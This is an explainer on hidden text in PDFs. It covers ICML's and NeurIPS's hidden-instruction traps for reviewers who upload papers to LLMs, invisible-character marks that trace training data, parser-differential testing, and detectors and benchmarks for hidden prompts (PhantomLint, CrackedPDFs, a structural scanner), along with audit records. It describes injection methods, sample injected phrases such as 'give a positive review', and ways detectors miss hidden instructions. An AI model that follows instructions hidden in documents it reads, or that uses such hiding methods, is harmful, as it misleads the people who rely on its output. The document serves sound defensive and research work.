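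The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now prohibits authors from inserting such instructions, and can reject the paper or every paper by the same authors. For its 2026 conference, it also adopted two policies for reviewers. Policy A prohibits any use of language models, and Policy B allows reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Authors can require Policy A for their own paper, but must then be willing to follow it as reviewers, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*.

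*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers used hidden text to enforce Policy A. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, not directly visible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a language model and copied its answer would submit a review containing both phrases.

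Choosing the phrases at random keeps false alarms rare. A person who writes a review unaided might use one of the phrases, but would be flagged only for using both of the phrases drawn for that paper. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. They also read every flagged review in case the reviewer had quoted the phrases to report the hidden instruction.

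| Result at ICML 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke Policy A | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged | 51 |
| Papers rejected as a result | 497, about 2% of submissions |

The rejected papers were the submissions of 398 of these reviewers, who had agreed to review in connection with their own papers. The organisers did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews.

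The 795 reviews are a minimum, because a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's answer, and news of the method was public for almost the whole review period. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the rate may depend on how a model reads the PDF. A model that received only page images would never get the instruction, so two reviewers who broke the same rule in the same way could have different chances of being caught. The organisers did not use general detectors of machine-written text, whose results on a PDF can also depend on the order in which an extractor returns the words.

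The hidden text was in every submission, including those sent to reviewers under Policy B. ICML's *LLM Policy* allows these reviewers to give a paper to a language model that meets its privacy requirements. The organisers took no action against them, but the hidden instruction could still have influenced the model's answers.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions for its 2026 meeting. It prohibits reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one instruction was to include phrases such as "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write that, so it is much weaker evidence of chatbot use than ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that could make the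 method less effective.

Some reviewers found the instructions without using a language model. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word, and the conversion made some of the instructions visible. He assumed that one paper's authors had cheated and at first rejected it, but reversed the decision after finding an instruction in a second paper. The hidden text didn't show who had inserted it. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who didn't ask could have rejected a paper whose authors hadn't cheated.

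Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from chatbots. Both conferences relied on extracted text including instructions that were not visible on the page, so a PDF tool that removed hidden text would remove the organisers' instructions as well as those from dishonest authors.

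### Invisible marks that trace training data

Authors may also want to know whether someone has trained a model on their work. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, published in October 2025 by researchers in France and Spain, proposes marking documents with invisible characters. The method is for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

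Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. The owner repeats the cue between the words of one passage, then repeats the reply, along with the end of the cue, between the words of the next. A model trained on many such documents learns that the reply follows the cue. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it a passage containing the cue and looks for the reply in its output. This check doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

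A statistical test limits false accusations. A trusted organisation gives the owner K random marks. The owner picks one at random, records the choice in a way that prevents later changes, and uses it in the documents. During the check, the owner tries all K marks and ranks them by how often the model produces their replies. If the model never trained on the documents, the chosen mark has no advantage over the others. The chance that it ranks among the top k is therefore limited:

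false-alarm rate ≤ k/K

With 100 marks and a rule that the chosen one must come first, the rate is at most 1%.

The researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on collections of blogs, poems and news articles. Each collection had 1,000 documents, of which 40 or 60 carried a mark. The test detected the mark in 29 of 30 combinations of model, collection and mark (96.7%), so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. In more than 100,000 attempts, the models never produced the reply for a mark that had not been used. With only ten marked documents, they hardly ever produced the reply. An author with one article in a large collection would therefore probably learn nothing from the test, and the researchers do not claim that the method works for the initial training of a large model.

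A mark is useful only if it reaches the training data. The researchers tried 130 invisible characters in several settings:

| Setting | Characters that survived, of 130 |
|---|---|
| Posts and pages on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub | 130, some in an escaped form |
| Cleaning software for five public corpora | 130 |
| Cleaning software for the Pile, another public corpus | 123 |
| PDF in the DejaVu Sans font, extracted with PyMuPDF | 20 |
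| PDF in the Helvetica font, extracted with PyMuPDF | 2 |

Some of the cleaning programs gave marked text a lower quality score, which could exclude the whole document. The owner might not mind, since the model would then not train on the document. In PDFs, how much of the mark survives copying also depends on the viewer. Text copied from the first PDF kept 20 characters in Gmail's viewer, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. A publisher who releases books as PDFs could therefore lose most of the mark before any cleaning begins.

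These results apply to existing software, which developers can easily change. Removing invisible characters is a sensible defence against hidden messages and broken words, but it also erases the marks. A narrower filter for suspicious patterns would probably catch them too, because each mark consists of groups of four invisible characters, which ordinary text rarely contains. Standard Unicode normalisation leaves many invisible characters in place, so a developer who relies on it may keep the marks without knowing it.

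Authors want cleaning software to preserve their marks, but developers and users have good reasons to remove them. An author cannot tell from a missing mark whether a developer removed it to hide the use of the text or to protect the model. The researchers stress that removal causes missed detections but does not raise the false-alarm rate. A surviving mark can still mislead, because the proposal does not prevent someone from copying it into unrelated documents. The researchers also warn that the marks may be unacceptable in official electronic documents because they change a file's bytes.

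## How to find and check for disagreements between parsers

The most direct way to find a parser differential is to give the same file to several programs and compare the results, which researchers call differential testing. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, because the goal is to find disagreements. Liu and Ming found their 25 extraction gaps this way, starting from 532 groups of generated PDFs.

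Comparing programs only with each other misses any mistake they all share. All 16 PDF programs in that study returned fully transparent text, so comparing their extracted text would have shown no disagreement over it. The researchers found the problem because they also compared the text with the displayed page.

### A million PDFs and 20 parsers

Much of the work on comparing PDF programs came from Safe Documents (SafeDocs), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *SafeDocs*, the programme aimed to work out which syntax programs accept in practice, choose a simpler, unambiguous subset, and build tools for writing parsers that programmers can prove correct.

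One product of the programme is the Format Analysis Workbench, free software that runs any number of parsers on a collection of files and stores the results. In *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench*, Menon and Woods describe running 20 parsers on 1,040,628 PDFs. This took about 13 days with 96 processor cores on four computers, or roughly 100 seconds of processor time per file if all the cores were busy throughout.

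The workbench turns the results into yes-or-no features, such as whether a program crashed or printed a particular error message. A set of 10,000 PDFs produced more than 320,000 of them. To find a possible cause of feature A, the workbench calculates how much more often A occurs in files with another feature, B, than in files without it:

ARR(A, B) = P(A | B) − P(A | not B)

Absolute risk reduction (ARR) is a measure from epidemiology. Suppose two renderers disagree about 90% of the files with a mislabelled font, but only 1% of the other files. The ARR is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, which makes the mislabelled font a likely cause. A score near zero would suggest no connection. A high score is not proof, because the program that wrote the PDFs could have caused both the faulty label and the disagreement, so an analyst still has to inspect some of the files.

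Rendered pages are harder to compare than error messages because two renderers rarely produce the same pixels. Menon and Woods align the two images, correct for differences in background and darkness, and look for the small area where the images still differ most. They found that two common renderers, MuPDF and pdftoppm, drew 422 of 10,000 PDFs very differently. The main cause was incorrectly labeled fonts. For example, several fonts had their type listed only as "Type", and the renderers' output differed for every file that contained one. The rate of about 4% depends on the collection and may not apply to the files a company receives. The workbench also found 24 polyglots among 10,000 files.

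Another SafeDocs team had compiled reference decisions on which PDFs were valid. In about two hours, an analyst used the parsers' messages to write rules that matched those decisions with no false positives and 0.5% false negatives. The analyst developed the rules against the same decisions, so these error rates don't measure how well the rules would work on new files.

### From a disagreement to its cause

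Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes a parser disagreement caused by a gap in the PDF standard. Galois, a software research company, was writing the rules of PDF in DaeDaLus, a language precise enough for a computer to generate a parser from them. PDF lets small images use either full or abbreviated names for their properties, such as Width or W. Since the first version of PDF in 1993, the standard had not specified which value to use when an image had both names with conflicting values.

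Galois opened a test file with eight such images in six prominent viewers. The viewers disagreed with each other, and individual viewers did not apply the same rule to every image. The PDF Association's technical group decided that the abbreviated name takes precedence, rather than declaring such files invalid or telling programs to use the last value. Galois thinks the best correction is usually a simple rule that many programs already follow. After about a year of this work, Galois's *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reported seven new issues that the PDF Association planned to fix.

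A disagreement can also come from a change to one program. *Analysis Methods and Tooling for Parsers* (Speers, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a SafeDocs exercise in which the researchers were given ten PDFs and had to identify two features, used in those files, that someone had added to a PDF library. A control team compared the original and modified programs with two standard tools, which missed one feature because they compare executable code and that change was in a table of data. The researchers found it by recording each program's parsing steps on the same file and looking for the point where the records diverged. They first had to label parts of the library by hand, and an auditor would seldom start with files known to trigger the change.

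Developers can also compare a program with the standard, if the standard's rules are machine-readable. The Arlington PDF Model, the set of tables that Liu and Ming searched for possible gaps, provides many of the PDF standard's rules in this form. In May 2021 it covered 514 PDF objects and encoded more than 5,000 rules, according to the PDF Association. By then it had exposed malformed files and led to changes in the PDF 2.0 standard that removed ambiguities, corrected errors and brought the text closer to what programs did in practice. The PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model* explains that developers must still use the model together with the written standard.

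### Three checks on incoming files

A company that receives thousands of documents a day needs something faster than 20 parsers. It has three main options:

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structural scan | Searches the file for features that can make its page and extracted text differ | Any mechanism that the rules don't cover |
| Comparison of page and text | Renders the page, reads it with OCR and compares the result with the extracted text | Differences hidden by OCR or rendering errors |
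| One strict parser | Rejects files that break the format's rules and gives every user the same result | False information in a valid file |

Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text is the most general check, because it doesn't depend on how someone created the difference. To save time, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) checks only suspicious passages. It searches the extracted text for anything that resembles an instruction to a language model, such as "give a positive review". It then renders that part of the page, reads it with OCR and reports words that OCR did not find. OCR can sometimes read near-white letters that people can't see, so the program blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

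Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted for the ICML 2025 conference. It flagged three (0.09%), all false positives caused by OCR errors. It found no hidden instructions, although ICML's organisers had reported some in accepted papers. Authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

PhantomLint also found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that Murray had confirmed contained it. However, Murray had found many of these documents by searching the web for phrases similar to those on PhantomLint's list, which made them easier to detect. The tool would ignore an invoice whose extracted total was 180 euros instead of 130, since a number doesn't resemble an instruction. It took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

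Any such comparison also depends on the renderer, so Prism, the defence for Office files in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, uses two renderers for uncertain layouts. For font tricks alone, the glyph check from *PDF Mirage* is an alternative that takes less work.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus, who led SafeDocs, recommends generating the parsers for every part of a system from one machine-readable description of the format and treating any deviation from it as fatal. Bratus also advises against searching input for known bad sequences and "fixing" them, because attackers can bypass such repairs or use them to make harmless input dangerous, as happened with some HTML sanitisers.

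This guidance is for military sensor systems, whose builders can agree on a format and a parser. A company cannot choose the software its suppliers use to make invoices, and a strict parser would reject some legitimate but malformed invoices. Building such a parser seems feasible, even for PDF. *Daedalus* (2024) describes a reference parser built with the PDF Association. A team tested several parsers, and this was the only one in which they found no defects. But a strict parser prevents disagreements only if everyone uses its output. If a language model receives text from the strict parser and an employee opens the original in another viewer, they may still read different things.

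### CrackedPDFs

The CrackedPDFs benchmark, published in July 2026, tests whether detectors can find hidden instructions in a PDF from its structure, its text or both. Thienpreecha and Subramanian started with 4,983 computer-generated documents, including memos, invoices and worksheets. They made several versions of each, some with hidden instructions and others with only harmless changes, for a total of 29,322 PDFs. The harmless changes make it harder for a detector to succeed just by noticing edits. They kept all versions of each document together in either the training data or the test data, so a detector could not recognise a test document from training.

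The test set had 2,919 files, and 973 of them contained hidden instructions. The detectors' F1 scores varied widely:

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Trained on structure and text (hybrid) | 0.960 |
| Trained on structure alone (XGBoost) | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Trained on structure alone (logistic regression) | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's filter, given extracted text | 0.390 |

A program that flagged every file would have scored 0.5, so the weaker of the two structure-only detectors was useless here. PromptGuard found only 25% of the files with hidden instructions. Another text-only detector scored perfectly, but the researchers discounted the result because it relied partly on markers and phrases that the benchmark's own software had inserted.

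The hybrid detector missed two of the 973 files and raised 78 false alarms. In a separate comparison of each file with a harmlessly changed version of the same document, it classified 95.9% correctly. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmlessly changed files, and that these made up nearly all its false alarms. A company whose staff often edit PDFs could therefore see many more false alarms than one that receives untouched files.

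Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would work as well on real documents. The original documents were all one page long and came from 14 templates, and the researchers inserted the hidden text with their own software. The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods it was not trained on. When the instructions were in acrostics, it scored the tampered file higher than its harmless match only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark does not include attackers who adapt to the detector, and it tests for hidden instructions, not false prices or names.

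### A fast scanner and its false alarms

Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 gaps, regardless of the text's content. These structures include replacement text for extractors, text that the renderer doesn't paint, and fonts with missing information. The scanner flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had written each rule for the file it had to detect. It also flagged five of seven samples from another project's toolkit for hiding prompts. The other two used metadata and invisible Unicode characters, which the rules don't cover.

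To measure false alarms, the researchers scanned 5,000 ordinary web PDFs and 4,722 academic papers:

| Type of gap | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The scanner marked none of the reading-order findings as high confidence, because columns and tables are normal. The font rules flagged about one in 15 academic papers, because the typesetting software TeX often produces fonts without a ToUnicode table. The researchers inspected 30 of the high-confidence font findings, and all 30 were harmless.

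On the academic papers, the scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, while rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same computer. For a company with one million PDFs, those limits give:

- Scanning: 1,000,000 × 0.3 seconds ≈ 83 hours
- Rendering and OCR: 1,000,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 5,556 hours

At the rate for web PDFs, the semantic override rules alone would flag about 4,600 harmless files. Suppose that ten files are hostile and the scanner catches all of them. The share of flags that are correct is then:

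10 / (10 + 4,600) ≈ 0.2%

If the company blocked every flagged file, it would reject about 460 harmless documents for each hostile one. But one in 461 flagged files is hostile, compared with one in 100,000 files overall. Rendering and OCR on the flagged files alone would take about 26 hours, for a total of 109 hours instead of 5,556. Liu and Ming make a similar recommendation, to use the scanner to choose files for a closer check rather than to block them automatically.

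The estimate is rough. The 0.46% comes from 23 files, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 0.7%, or 3,000 to 7,000 flags. The processing times were measured on academic papers, which may be longer or shorter than a company's documents. The closer check can't find a hostile file that the scanner missed, so the company might also render a random sample of unflagged files.

### Using canaries to identify a parser

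The company also needs to know how its AI service extracts text, but the provider might not disclose this. Canaries can provide evidence, because parsers make different mistakes on the same file. Liu and Ming combined four of their tests in one PDF: a false ToUnicode entry, a three-column page and two fonts with missing information. Each of the 16 programs in their panel produced a different combination of results.

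They then looked for the smallest set of tests that could distinguish seven PDF loaders for LangChain, and chose two. One page showed the code LARK-27 with a hidden XQ9, and the other was the font test that displays ABC:

| Loader | Text from the code test | Text from the font test |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | Glyph names |
| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
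| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | Glyph names |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

Liu and Ming report that the two tests distinguish all 21 pairs of loaders. However, their published results for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner are identical, so the results show a difference for only 20 pairs.

The researchers in these experiments knew which programs they were testing and could read the exact output, but an auditor of a live product often sees only the model's answer. The service may have cleaned the text, split it into pieces or switched to OCR, and any of these steps can change the pattern or make two parsers look the same. The service may also use a parser the auditor has never tested.

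A product's description of its own tools can be incomplete. Kimi's web chat showed that it had used PyPDF2, but one of its answers did not fit PyPDF2's output. Adobe's desktop reader and its online extraction service had different gaps, so knowing which company made a tool is not enough to predict its gaps. Liu and Ming therefore treat a matching pattern as evidence of how a service handles PDFs, not as proof of which program or version it uses. An auditor can still use that evidence to judge whether hidden text is likely to reach the model. The auditor should repeat the test with long documents, because a service may handle them differently, as Gemini's web chat did.

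### What an audit record needs

Suppose a model misreports the total on an invoice and the customer complains a year later. If the service has changed its parser by then, rerunning the file could give the correct total and make the complaint look unfounded.

Rules for handing documents to investigators are a partial guide to what the company should keep. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long asked for more than one form of the same document. In its *Data Delivery Standards* (2013), it asked for page images and searchable text, plus the original files for email and other electronic documents. Its August 2026 standards require a separate text file for each document and an index file that points to the page images.

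These standards are for investigations, and their use for AI records is an inference. The table shows how they and the US evidence rules could support such a record:

| What to keep | Why | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | An expert can extract and render it again | SEC standards of 2013 |
| Its hash | Shows that the file has not changed | The committee note to Rule 902(14) on comparing hashes |
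| The extracted text | Shows what text the model received | SEC standards of 2013 and 2026 |
| The rendered page | Shows what a person could see | SEC standards of 2013 and 2026 |
| The parser, its version and its settings | Makes it possible to repeat the extraction | Inference |
| The renderer and its version | Makes it possible to repeat the rendering | Inference |

Parser versions matter because an update can change the extracted text, as happened with pandoc. The Format Analysis Workbench stores a version number for each parser for a similar reason. Menon and Woods describe how the workbench reruns the affected tests when a developer changes that number.

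A company that uses an AI service usually can't save the extracted text, because the service doesn't show it. The company could ask the provider for a copy, or extract the text itself and send that to the model instead of the PDF. If it extracts the text itself, it knows exactly what text it sent, but the model doesn't receive the page images unless the company sends those too. So that an expert can reconstruct the model's input, the record should also include the question, the model's version, any page images and, for a long document, the passages that the service selected. The company should keep the answer as well, because a language model can respond differently to the same input later.
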